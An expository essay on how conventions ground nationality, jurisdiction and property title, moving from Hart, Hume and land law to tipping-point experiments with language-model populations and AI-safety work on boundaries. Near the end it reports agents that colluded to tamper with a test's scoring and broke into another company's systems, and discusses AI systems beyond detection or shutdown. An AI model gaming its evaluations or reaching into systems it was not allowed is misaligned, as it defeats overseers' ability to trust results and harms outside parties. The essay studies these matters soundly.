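Malta used to grant its nationality in exchange for fixed payments or investments, and a Maltese national is automatically a citizen of the European Union. In April 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Union citizenship* that the scheme broke EU law. Member states set their own conditions for nationality, but those conditions must be consistent with EU law, under which nationality rests on solidarity, good faith and reciprocal rights and duties. Malta could be right about who was Maltese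 under its own statute and still lose, because the dispute was also about citizenship of the Union.

### Two courts, and a court that judges itself

Courts face the same difficulty over jurisdiction. When the British company Laker Airways collapsed in 1982, its liquidator sued a group of rival airlines in Washington under American competition law. Two of the rivals, both British, persuaded the English courts to order Laker not to pursue them in America. The judge in Washington ordered other defendants not to seek similar orders in London. Each court had good grounds under its own law, since the alleged plot concerned flights to and from the United States, while Laker and two of the defendants were British. No higher court had authority over both, and the deadlock lasted until 1984, when the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, lifted the English orders.

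Inside the European Union, a shared rule usually prevents this. If the same parties bring the same dispute in two member states, the second court must wait until the first has decided whether it has jurisdiction. American federal courts have a similar first-to-file rule. A company that expects to lose can exploit the European rule by filing first in a country with slow courts, a tactic lawyers call a torpedo, so that its opponent has to wait for years.

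A court may also have to decide whether it has jurisdiction. Guatemala had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court for five years, ending on 26 January 1952, and Liechtenstein filed its claim about Nottebohm less than six weeks before that date. Guatemala argued that the Court's power over it had since expired. It also argued that the Court could not rule on this objection, because the article that lets the Court settle disputes about its own jurisdiction covered only disputes about the type of claim.

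In the *Nottebohm Case* (1953), the International Court of Justice held that it could decide whether it had jurisdiction over Liechtenstein's claim against Guatemala. Article 36(6) of its Statute lets the Court settle disputes over its jurisdiction, and the Court found nothing in the article's broad wording that excluded this dispute. It also adopted the principle, generally recognised by states since the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration between the United States and Britain, that an international tribunal may decide on its own jurisdiction unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Guatemala's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction had expired while the case was pending, but the judges unanimously held that the Court kept jurisdiction because Liechtenstein had filed its claim before the expiry.

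The Court's power to rule on its own jurisdiction came from a treaty that Guatemala had joined and from a practice among states that was older than the Court. The ruling looks circular because it seems to count only if the Court already has some jurisdiction, but it did not create the power it relied on. When the law student in the practice trial announces that he has jurisdiction, no treaty or practice gives his announcement any effect.

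The Court has the power to settle the matter, but it can still be wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared a final court to the official scorer in a game. Players must accept the score he gives, but he is supposed to apply the scoring rule, and he can get it wrong. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

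### What law adds to custom

Hart's main work, *The Concept of Law* (1961), explains what a community gains when it moves from custom to law. Hart imagines a small society with only rules about what people must and must not do, such as Hume's neighbours might develop. He finds three weaknesses in such a society and, for each, a type of rule that cures it.

- Nobody can settle doubts about what the rules are. A *rule of recognition* gives the marks by which people can tell that a rule belongs to the system, such as that Parliament enacted it.
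- Customs change only slowly, and in the extreme case nobody can release or transfer a right. *Rules of change* let a legislature make new rules and let private people alter their own position, for example by selling a field.
- Quarrels about whether somebody broke a rule can go on indefinitely. *Rules of adjudication* say who may decide such quarrels and how.

Hart calls these secondary rules because they are about other rules. Rules of adjudication create jurisdiction, and rules of change confer the power to make each transfer in a chain of title. The rule of recognition also explains why two articles of the Italian Civil Code mattered in a London court. Under the English rule of recognition, decisions of higher courts are law, and one such decision, *Cammell v Sewell*, requires the judge to apply the law of the place of sale.

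In *What Is Law?* (2012), the economist and lawyer Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast give a different account of what law adds. They leave out police and prisons and ask how ordinary people could punish wrongdoing themselves. In their model, a seller deals with two buyers, who can punish bad conduct by refusing to buy. Only a boycott by both buyers deters the seller.

In this example of the buyers' problem, each buyer who joins a boycott loses 1, but if both join, the seller behaves better and each buyer gains 2. The first number in each cell is buyer A's payoff.

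| | B boycotts | B keeps buying |
|---|---|---|
| **A boycotts** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **A keeps buying** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each buyer wants to boycott only if the other will. Both boycotting is an equilibrium, and so is both continuing to buy. They might manage to boycott together if they were sure they agreed on what counts as a wrong, but buyer A may think late delivery is cheating while buyer B objects only to short weight. A then has to guess how B will see each incident.

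In Hadfield and Weingast's solution, an institution publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not, and the buyers boycott only when it finds conduct wrongful. The institution needs no power of its own, because it works by giving the buyers a shared signal. In the experiments of McAdams and Nadler, a legal rule coordinated the two people in a dispute, whereas here the classification coordinates the bystanders who might punish one of them. Medieval Iceland came close to this arrangement. Its courts could declare a man an outlaw, but the country had no executive to carry out the sentence, so the winning party and his allies had to do it.

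The model also implies some familiar features of law. The classification has to be public, clear and fairly stable, or buyers cannot predict what the others will do. It has to apply to new cases, since sellers will invent new ways of cheating. And each buyer must find it close enough to his own idea of a wrong that following it is better than having no order. Many classifications could meet that last condition, so the model does not determine which one a society will have. It also assumes that everybody watches the same institution, but in the Laker case there were two.

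### The rule at the top

If the judge's authority over the field comes from a statute, and the statute counts as law because Parliament enacted it, one can still ask why Parliament's enactments count as law. Another statute cannot settle this, since it would count only if statutes already did. Hart's answer is that the highest rule of recognition exists as a matter of fact, because courts and other officials use it in practice to identify the law. He compared asking whether this rule is valid to asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris, then used to check all other measures, was itself a metre long.

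The account of institutions as equilibria also applies to how officials identify the law. If one judge alone began taking her law from another source, higher courts would reverse her decisions and bailiffs would ignore them. Other judges have the same reason to keep to the common source, although a different one could have worked if they had all used it. Villagers with a custom of first possession coordinate on who may use each field, whereas officials coordinate on where to look for the answer. Almost everyone else can then rely on the officials. Hart thought a legal system exists when officials accept the rules for identifying law as common standards and most private people obey the resulting laws, for whatever reason.

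This partly answers Searle's complaint that nobody could establish that several billion people are in equilibrium. One would need to study only the judges and officials of one country, whose decisions are on record. But Hart held that officials, besides being in equilibrium, must treat the rule as a standard and criticise colleagues who depart from it, and the dispute about what "ought" means can arise again about these officials.

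Ronald Dworkin, Hart's most influential critic, argued in *Law's Empire* (1986) that judges disagree too deeply for their practice to be the foundation of law. One of his main examples concerns title. In 1882 Elmer Palmer, a sixteen-year-old in New York State, poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his property in a will and seemed likely to change it. The will met every requirement of the state's statute on wills, which did not mention murder. In 1889 a majority of the state's highest court refused to let Elmer inherit, relying on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. One judge wrote a dissent arguing that the statute settled the matter.

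In Barry Smith's example, a murderer buries a homeowner in her own cellar, and his neighbours are wrong only about the facts. The judges in Elmer's case knew the facts and had read the same statute, but they disagreed over whether the law was the statute's words alone or those words read in the light of general principles. Dworkin reasoned that if law were only what officials agree to treat as law, there would have been no law on the point, and both sides would have been confused or pretending when they argued about what it was. He concluded that judges find the law by interpreting past practice in its morally best light, and that different judges may interpret it differently.

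One reply is that people can share a rule and dispute its application. All the judges in Elmer's case treated the state's statutes and earlier decisions as sources of law, and everyone accepted that a majority of the court would decide. In a postscript published posthumously in 1994, Hart said that the rule of recognition, like any other rule, can be uncertain at its edges. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter went further in *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement* (2009), suggesting that judges in such cases are either mistaken to think existing law contains an answer or are presenting a change in the law as a discovery. He added that these cases are rare compared with the enormous number of legal questions that nobody disputes.

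Leiter attributes an uncomfortable amount of error or pretence to judges, but his point about numbers is good, since nearly every field changes hands without a philosophical argument. Dworkin's objection is stronger for unusual cases. Between 1882 and 1889, no one could have worked out who owned the grandfather's farm from a complete record of what New York's judges agreed on. The vote produced an answer because the judges agreed on who could settle the question, even though they disagreed about the law.

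### Ten years on somebody else's land

Law can also turn a brute fact into title. Under adverse possession, a person who occupies land as if he owned it, without the owner's permission, may become the owner if he stays long enough. The required time depends on the country and, in England and Wales, on whether the land is in the official register.

| Land in England and Wales | Time on the land | Result |
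|---|---|---|
| Not in the register | 12 years | The owner's title ends |
| In the register | 10 years | The occupier may apply to become the registered owner, and the Land Registry notifies the current one |
| In the register, after an objection defeats the application | 2 more years | The occupier may apply again and normally succeeds if nobody has taken steps to remove him |

An owner who objects normally defeats the first application. Parliament allowed three exceptions: where it would be unconscionable for the owner to insist on her rights, where the occupier has some other right to the land, and where a neighbour has reasonably believed for at least ten years that a strip along the boundary was his. In 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Brown v Ridley* that those ten years of belief need not continue until the application is made.

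The stricter rules for registered land date from 2003. Before then, an owner could lose registered land to someone who had occupied it for twelve years, without ever being notified. The Grahams, a farming family in Berkshire, kept using about 23 hectares after their grazing agreement ended in 1983. The company that owned the land hoped to develop it and did nothing to remove them. In 2002 the House of Lords held that the company had lost the land, and in 2007 the European Court of Human Rights found, by ten votes to seven, that this did not violate the company's right to property. Today the Land Registry would write to the company before it could lose the land.

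A film of the Grahams' fields would have shown cattle grazing before and after the agreement ended, but nothing in it would have marked the day the grazing began to count towards ownership. The man who ploughs the woman's field for ten years gains no claim to it because he has her permission, whereas a trespasser who did the same could apply to take it from her. So even where possession can lead to ownership, an observer has to know whether the possessor had permission, and watching the ploughing would not reveal that.

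English law gives the register an even larger role than possession. Suppose a forger, posing as the woman, sells her field to an honest buyer and the Land Registry enters the buyer's name. The forged deed transfers nothing by itself. But under the Land Registration Act 2002, the entry makes the buyer the legal owner until the register is corrected, so anyone who copies the mistaken entry before then names the legal owner correctly. The woman can ask for a correction. If the buyer is in possession and did not contribute to the mistake by fraud or carelessness, she may fail unless leaving the entry would be unjust. If she fails, the Registry compensates her. In most American states, where public offices record deeds without guaranteeing title, she would remain the owner throughout despite the forged deed.

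### Is anything about ownership independent of the law?

These differences suggest that a legislature can draw the limits of property wherever it likes, and many lawyers think so. If property is a bundle of separate rights, a legislature can add or remove any of them, and there is no further fact about what property really is.

The American legal scholar James Toomey (2023) disagrees in part, arguing in *Property's Boundaries* that the question of what can be owned has a true answer outside the law. He separates this from the questions of what should be owned, who should own what, and how the law should govern ownership, which legislatures may decide. Nobody owns land in Antarctica because of a treaty, for example, even though people could own it. On his view, ownership is a relationship of absolute control, so a thing can be owned if and only if a person could in principle control it absolutely.

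Toomey uses the theory to judge a dispute over Henrietta Lacks's cells. In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took part of her tumour for research without her consent, and cells grown from it became the basis of a large industry. Her estate sued in 2021, claiming that the material had been stolen. Toomey argues that Lacks owned the cells of her tumour, since people can control cells, but that neither she nor her estate ever owned the cell line. The cell line is distinct from those cells and shares only genetic information with them, and nobody can control information that is open to anyone. He treats patents and copyrights as statutory rights modelled on ownership, or as rough approximations of an inventor's temporary control over a new idea.

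Courts have disagreed about whether people own material taken from their bodies. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California rejected the property claim of a man whose doctors had used his spleen for research. In 2009 the English Court of Appeal held that men who had stored sperm at a Bristol hospital owned it for the purposes of their claim over a freezer failure. On the view that legislatures and courts simply choose what can be owned, the two courts made different choices. Toomey's theory implies that the Californian court made a mistake, because people can control body tissue.

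Toomey's theory is weaker for things that exist only through rules. A shareholder controls her shares only because company law, a register and the courts give effect to her instructions, and the same is true of money in a bank. Toomey could call these analogies too, as he does with patents, but then much of modern wealth would lie outside the core of ownership. Control also doesn't identify the owner. D'Annone had the carvings and Winkworth had not held them for years, but that did not settle who owned them. English and Italian law agree that a carving can be owned but disagree about who should own it, a question Toomey leaves to legislatures.

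Henry Smith's *Entitlements to Things in a Complex World* (2023) takes a position between Toomey's and the bundle theory. It rejects the assumption that each right in the bundle can be changed without affecting the others. A field's moisture, nutrients and sunlight work together, and if one person may pick the berries while another hunts the rabbits, it becomes harder to tell who on the land is breaking a rule. It is therefore usually simpler to keep connected uses together, let one person decide among them and tell everyone else to stay out. This could explain why such different legal systems treat a field or a carving as one thing with an owner, without supposing that ownership exists before any law or custom. A legislature could still split the field into a hundred separate rights, but the farmers would then have to negotiate before anyone could plough.

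## When do conventional boundaries hold, and when do they shift or fail?

A rule that lets one person decide about a field while everyone else stays out lasts only as long as nearly everyone complies. A few people might start to ignore it, or a larger group might commit to a different rule. The payoffs might also change, so that respecting the boundary no longer benefits everybody, or no longer benefits the strongest. If the rule is an equilibrium, no one gains by breaking it alone while everyone else follows it, but two people might still gain by breaking it together.

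In the village where the first-comer uses the land, a single villager who switches to the rule that the latecomer uses it earns 0.5 per meeting instead of 1.5, so he has a reason to switch back. Now suppose that a share *p* of the villagers follow the latecomer's rule. A first-comer who uses the plot gets 2 if the other person gives way and 0 if they fight, which averages 2(1 − *p*). A latecomer who uses it averages 2*p*. Either would get 1 by abstaining. So as long as *p* is below one half, the first-comer does better to use the plot and the latecomer does better to keep off. Occasional trespassers therefore harm their victims without giving anybody else a reason to switch rules.

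### A new name for a face

A minority could never overturn the rule in this game if everyone knew *p* exactly, but people judge what others will do from the few encounters they remember. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a determined minority must be to overturn a rule when people learn this way.

The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. They did not know the size of their group and were not paid for group-wide agreement, but every group quickly settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

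The confederates failed in every group where they made up 21 per cent or less, and succeeded in every group where they made up 25 per cent or more. In the failed attempts, an average of 6 per cent of the ordinary participants ended up using the new name. Where confederates made up 25 to 27 per cent of the group, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups of the same size, a single extra confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

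Centola and colleagues explain the threshold with a model in which people pick whichever name would have worked best with their recent partners. A simplified version shows why a quarter can be enough. Suppose each person remembers the last twelve partners and uses the name that most of them used, tossing a coin to break ties. If a fifth of the population is committed to the new name, chance leads about 1 per cent of the others to adopt it, and the share using it rises from 20 to about 21 per cent and stops there. If a quarter is committed, chance converts about 3 per cent of the others. The share rises to nearly 28 per cent, which makes further conversions more likely, and it keeps rising until almost everybody uses the new name.

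The model's threshold rises as people remember more encounters, but it stays well below one half even when they remember more than a hundred. The researchers warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. They also say the theory concerns people who have the same power and resources as everyone else and whose only advantage is their commitment.

Nobody was worse off after a group changed its name for the face, but a new rule of title can leave a family without its farm. Owners therefore have a reason to resist together, and usually have courts and police to help them. When the researchers modelled people with a bias towards the established name, the threshold rose only slightly. But liking a familiar name is a much weaker motive than wanting to keep one's land, so the experiment gives little idea of how many committed people it would take to overturn a system of title.

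A population can also change its convention without a committed minority, if everyone receives the same signal at once. At five in the morning on 3 September 1967, Swedish drivers moved from the left side of the road to the right. A group that tried to start this change by example would have caused accidents. The official announcement worked because it gave each driver reason to expect the others to switch at the same moment.

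### Populations of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had copies of large language models play the naming game. Most populations had 24 agents. In each interaction, two agents chose letters from a list, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last few interactions but was not told that it belonged to a larger population. All four models tested formed population-wide conventions, three of them within about fifteen rounds.

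Some letters won more often than chance, even where individual agents had no initial preference between them. In one test with the letters Q and M, the bias appeared only after the agents had some history. After two failed attempts of a particular kind, an agent chose M about 85 per cent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Ashery and colleagues call the letter that tends to win the strong convention and the other the weak convention.

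They then added agents that never changed their choice. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent, a single agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population had adopted. One population abandoned the weak convention with no committed agents at all. A true equilibrium would have survived in both cases, since no agent could gain by leaving a choice that everyone else was making. These agents sometimes left it anyway, so a population of models can appear to have a settled convention that its members are not stably disposed to keep.

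Critics objected that the models might only be reproducing what they had read about such experiments during training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites the collective bias and the tipping points as results that go beyond an agent repeating a word that has worked. This fairly answers the charge that the results are trivial, but the models may still have recognised the game. For predicting whether a deployed population will keep to its conventions, the cause of the behaviour matters less than the behaviour itself.

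Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that the size of the committed group needed to overturn a convention depends on what would replace it. They measured this threshold for every pair in a set of eight words. In populations built from a single DeepSeek model, a minority of 3 per cent could switch the population from one word to another, but switching it back took more than 63 per cent. Some changes were impossible for a committed group of any size. A group could sometimes succeed by first promoting a third word and then its target, but fewer than a tenth of these two-step routes took less total effort than the direct one.

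The position of the committed agents matters as well as their number. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents on a network, using an earlier study's record of how four models tended to choose after each possible recent history. In a network with hubs, meaning agents with many more contacts than the rest, the median threshold was 3 per cent when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they occupied the least connected positions. For most of the models, networks were also easier to tip than populations where anyone could meet anyone. The earlier experiments all used populations of that second kind, so they may overstate how stable conventions would be in practice. For land, a hub might be a registry or a large bank, since so many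 people follow its view of who owns what.

A convention can also stabilise without covering everyone. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 simulations with 16 language-model agents, each connected to three neighbours. They compared decentralised networks with more tightly clustered ones, and let the agents remember two, five or ten interactions. With the longest memory, the clustered networks settled about three times faster than the decentralised ones, but on several conventions at once. Neighbours matched each other about nine times in ten. Agents that linked different clusters did worst, because their neighbours followed different conventions. Border traders face a similar problem when the villages on either side have different customs about who may graze where.

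The threshold also depends on how much time is allowed for a change. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates simple agents that copy the majority around them while a committed minority moves through the network. In many configurations the minority eventually converted everyone, and only the speed varied. The model explicitly leaves out sanctions and institutional authority, so it applies better to greetings than to title, which an owner can call the police to enforce.

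### When keeping out stops paying

A change in payoffs can end a boundary even if nobody campaigns for a different one. The first-comer's rule requires people to give way only to somebody already on the land, while title requires them to keep off even when nobody is there. In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) works out when such restraint is rational, using the example of two drivers at a junction where both sometimes get a stop signal. A driver who ignores the signal gains if the other driver has stopped, but crashes if the other is going.

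The same reasoning applies to a stranger at the gate of a field. Suppose he gains *L* by entering if nobody is using the land and loses 1 if somebody is. If *e* is the chance that the field is empty, his expected gain is *eL* and his expected loss is 1 − *e*, so he enters only if *e* is more than 1/(1 + *L*). When *L* is 1, he stays out unless the field is more likely to be empty than in use. If somebody discovers oil and *L* rises to 9, he enters whenever *e* is more than one in ten.

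This calculation does not protect a field that everyone knows to be empty, however little the field is worth. The absent owner depends on penalties, or on people thinking it wrong to trespass, and the penalties must rise with the value of her land. This is one reason a custom that protected poor pasture for generations can collapse soon after a mineral discovery.

Payoffs can also change for only one side. Suppose two people want the same plot and one of them has become strong enough to get *w* from a fight, while the other still gets 0. The strong player's payoff comes first.

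| | Weak player uses | Weak player abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong player uses** | *w*, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Strong player abstains** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If *w* is less than 1, the strong player still does better to give way to a first-comer who stands her ground. If *w* is more than 1, he does better to use the land whatever she does. She can see this and leaves, because leaving brings her 1 and fighting would bring her 0. The order of arrival then makes no difference, even if both know the old rule.

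### Creatures too weak to resist

David Hume, who explained property by mutual restraint, saw that this explanation does not extend to those too weak to retaliate. In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines rational creatures living among people but so weak in body and mind that they are "incapable of all resistance" and could never retaliate. He concludes that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain people at all, so the creatures could have no property that their stronger neighbours were bound to respect.

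Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls Hume's passage controversial and takes it to require a rough equality of power. Baier notes in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume would not even call dealings with creatures who cannot resist "society", because society supposes a degree of equality. Those whose interests count in the bargaining make the conventions that create duties of justice, and this group excludes creatures who cannot resist.

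Hume's argument is mainly about where duties of justice come from. If they come from a convention that benefits everyone who takes part, they cannot extend to someone whose cooperation nobody needs. Hume can be read as approving of this exclusion, but he also thought people could be wrong about whom it applied to. He wrote that their superiority over American Indians had tempted Europeans to imagine that it applied to them, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

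Searle objected to Hindriks and Guala that mutual advantage can end, and asked whether the theft of land from Native Americans was supposed to be a Nash equilibrium. It may well have been. A settler who occupied tribal land with an army behind him had little to fear and would have gained nothing by being the only settler to refrain. An equilibrium theory of institutions therefore implies that dispossession can be as stable as ownership.

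### The Piankeshaw land

In 1773 and 1775, chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations sold large areas north of the Ohio River to private buyers. In 1818 William M'Intosh bought land there from the United States government. The heirs of Thomas Johnson, one of the earlier buyers, sued to remove him, and in 1823 the dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Johnson & Graham's Lessee v. McIntosh*.

The two sides agreed on most of the facts. Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion records that the chiefs had whatever authority to sell their own people could give them, and that the tribes rightfully possessed the land. He framed the question as whether US courts could recognise the title, and the court unanimously held that they could not. The tribes could go on living on the land, but only the government could buy it from them, so the private sales had transferred nothing that an American court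 would enforce.

Marshall based this on a rule that European powers had used among themselves. Of those powers, only the one that discovered a territory had the right to acquire it from the inhabitants, and the United States had taken over Britain's position. Like the villagers' rule, this one favored whoever arrived first. It worked between Britain, France and Spain, which could seriously harm one another and so had a reason to avoid fighting over every coast. The people already living there were first by any ordinary standard, but only arrivals from Europe counted.

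Marshall declined to discuss whether farmers have an abstract right to expel hunters from their territory. "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny," he wrote, whatever individuals might think of its justice. Justia, a legal publisher, summarises the holding as applying where most people's property in a territory derives from the conquest. By 1823 an American who questioned the rule was also questioning his neighbours' titles, and probably his own. Force had created this distribution of land, but people's expectations had come to support it.

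The change was slower than the word "conquest" suggests. In 1791 a confederacy of tribes destroyed most of an American army north of the Ohio, and the treaty that ended the war in 1795 left the tribes in possession of large areas in the region. The government negotiated over land while the tribes could still inflict heavy losses in a war, and became less careful as its strength grew. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, under which the government moved tribes west of the Mississippi.

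A jurisdictional boundary can fail even after a court has clearly defined it. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court under John Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia continued to press its claims, the federal government did not stop it, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of the Cherokee to leave. The Court's ruling was supposed to coordinate everyone else's behavior, but those with the power to act on it preferred a different outcome.

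### What can hold a stronger participant

One reply to Hume is that people usually meet again. In the game between Hume's neighbours, each gets 2 if both refrain from stealing and 1 if both steal, while a lone thief gets 3. Suppose each season is followed by another with probability *r*, and anyone who is robbed steals in every later season. A neighbour who always refrains expects 2/(1 − *r*) in total, while one who steals from the start expects 3 + *r*/(1 − *r*). Refraining is at least as good if *r* is one half or more, so neighbours who expect to keep living side by side can respect each other's crops out of self-interest.

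But the threat works only if the victim can carry it out. If the victim cannot steal back, the thief gets 3 every season instead of 2, so restraint is never the better choice, whatever the value of *r*. Repetition even leaves the weaker neighbour worse off, since she can expect to be robbed every season.

Other people can punish on a weak member's behalf. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, two buyers deter a dishonest seller by boycotting him together, though neither could deter him alone. H. L. A. Hart likewise thought law depended on the fact that nobody can dominate the rest for long without their cooperation, since even the strongest person has to sleep. He added that states are much less equal than people, which makes organised sanctions between them harder to sustain. The Piankeshaw had no outside power willing to boycott or fight the United States for their sake. Collective punishment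 therefore protects weak members only as long as the others together are stronger than any offender, expect one another to act, and think that the victim counts.

Searle's desire-independent reasons apply regardless of strength, and such obligations do affect the powerful. The Indian Removal Act passed the House of Representatives by only a handful of votes. Many of its opponents argued that the United States was bound by its treaties, though few of them had anything to fear from the tribes. A sense of obligation restrained many individuals but was not enough to restrain the government. Searle shows that a strong person can have a reason to respect a boundary, but his theory does not predict that the person will act on it.

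The equilibrium alone therefore does not restrain a participant strong enough to ignore sanctions. If such a participant respects other people's title, it does so because it cares about them, accepts the obligation, or still needs their cooperation for something else. This applies to a state or a company, and it would apply to an AI system that people could no longer detect, punish or switch off. In the game-theoretic model, only the internal penalty for breaking a rule remains, such as a guilty conscience. For an AI system, that penalty would depend on what its developers had managed to train into it.

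The experiments with language models do not test this case. They vary the number, stubbornness and position of the agents, but every agent earns points on the same terms and none is exempt from a penalty that applies to the others. The experiments are relevant to a more immediate danger, which is that someone who runs software agents can start as many committed copies as they can pay for, whereas a human movement has to persuade a quarter of a village one person at a time. A threshold that protects a convention among people may offer little protection once such agents take part.

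Passaro and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents worked together to tamper with the scoring of a test, and in doing so broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could still stop its agents, so they were not beyond sanctions. They had coordinated successfully with one another, but that coordination gave them no reason to respect the boundary of a company that was not part of it.

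## What would make a conventional boundary learnable from observation?

An agent with a reason to respect a company's or a farmer's boundary still has to find out where the boundary runs. Someone could tell it, or it could read the law. It might also infer the boundary from observation, as a child learns what a dog is without hearing a definition. For inference to work, title, membership and jurisdiction would have to leave a pattern in the world that very different learners would all pick up.

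John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, describes a general hypothesis about such patterns, the natural abstraction hypothesis, in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He expects many kinds of mind that learn about the same physical world to converge on roughly the same abstractions, meaning summaries that leave out most of the detail. He also expects these to be mostly the abstractions that humans use, and to consist mostly of information that still matters far from where it originated. For example, a water bottle contains a vast number of molecules, but someone across the room needs only about six numbers to describe its position and orientation.

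The way children learn words gives the hypothesis some support. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal introduction to the theory, calculates that there are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into "dog" and "not dog", so a learner relying only on labelled examples would need about 2^8,000,000 of them. People usually need between one and five. They must therefore have done nearly all the learning before they hear the word, by noticing patterns in the world that other people notice too. If ownership is such a pattern, an AI could form the concept by itself and would only have to learn which word goes with it.

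### Green lines and gas

The theory's central idea is the natural latent. A latent is a variable that a learner adds to its model of the world to explain what it observes. *The Concepts* introduces natural latents with an art project. Alice draws random purple and green lines on a sheet of paper and sends Bob a copy of the green lines only. Bob adds random purple lines of his own. Someone who has seen Alice's picture and wants to predict Bob's should remember all the green lines and can forget the purple ones. The green lines are a natural latent because they meet two conditions:

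- **Mediation:** Once the latent is known, the observed parts are independent of one another. Given the green lines, the rest of Alice's picture tells you nothing more about Bob's.
- **Redundancy:** A learner can recover the latent with any one part left out. If Alice's picture is lost, the green lines are still there in Bob's.

Temperature is the standard physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, a thermometer in any sizeable region gives the temperature of the whole. Someone who knows that temperature learns nothing more about the molecules in one region by studying those in another.

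A stronger form of redundancy requires that the latent be recoverable from each part alone. With two parts the two forms are equivalent, but with many parts the difference matters. *Natural Latents: The Math* uses the weaker form, which is easier to satisfy but gives looser error bounds.

Some systems have no natural latent. If a bent coin is tossed three times, the tosses are independent given the coin's bias, but one or two tosses are too few to work out that bias. With a thousand tosses, the first 500 and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate. Similarly, a single dog may have three legs, but any large random batch of dogs gives much the same picture of what dogs are like.

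### What the theorem guarantees

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about two learners, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Their models make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and each model has its own latent, which fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his model looks like inside, if and only if hers is a natural latent, with redundancy in the strong form. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could then calculate hers.

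A natural latent is enough because X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so his latent must contain any information they share. Alice can recover her latent from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, so it is shared information, and Bob's latent must contain it. The converse holds because Bob may choose any latent that makes X₁ and X₂ independent. He could choose X₁ itself, since nothing is left to explain about X₁ once it is known. For Alice's latent to be a function of that choice, she must be able to recover it from X₁ alone, and the same argument applies to X₂.

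The result still holds approximately with small errors, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of doubt about which side won the first. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of doubt about that winner. This bound is twice the redundancy error of 0.058 bits plus the mediation error, which is zero here.

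The theorem does not show that any particular concept is a natural latent, or that one exists for a given set of observations. It assumes that the two learners already agree on their predictions and on how to divide what they see into parts. It guarantees only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell note that the learners would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. To apply the theorem to property, one has to identify the observed parts and check whether knowing the owner makes them independent.

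### Skins, fences and frontiers

Some researchers hope that boundaries are natural abstractions. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects their proposals. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions, in physical space or an abstract space such as a computer network. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard and a national border. The mathematical version uses a Markov blanket, a layer of variables that everything passing between inside and outside has to go through. The surface of the body is close to a Markov blanket, since almost anything that reaches a person's heart from outside must first cross it.

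David Dalrymple, known as davidad, wants to use such boundaries in a safety plan for advanced AI. He conjectures that people could list understandable features of the future, most of them boundary violations, and that an AI that kept them all close to zero would very probably avoid a catastrophe. An AI under these rules could not let people die of violence or a pandemic, but it would not have to cure cancer, which arises inside a person's boundary. In the written dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he says he wants to formalise prohibitions on harming people and disrespecting their autonomy, and perhaps on excluding them from cooperation.

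Causal separation helps identify bodies but is a poor guide to title. The fence around a rented house separates the tenants' life from the neighbours', but the landlord is also outside it. A learner that looked for Markov blankets would therefore find who possesses the house rather than who owns it. Where a border crosses open country, almost all the separation comes from officials who enforce different rules on either side. Critch says he does not count just any social norm as a boundary, which leaves most of title outside his proposal, although his list of boundaries includes a fence and a border.

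A commenter on the dialogue with davidad thinks boundaries could be used to formalise property rights or a municipality's sovereignty, but observes that culture, local law and custom constrain both, so they "vary wildly". Someone would then have to choose between several possible boundaries. The commenter also finds hard cases for bodies, such as when a foetus gets its own boundary, or how much alcohol one person may serve another before it counts as a violation. Davidad gives the example of a patient who consents to surgery. The surgeon's knife crosses the skin just as an attacker's would, so even the clearest physical boundary needs a rule about permission to determine whether someone has violated it.

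### Five signs of an owner

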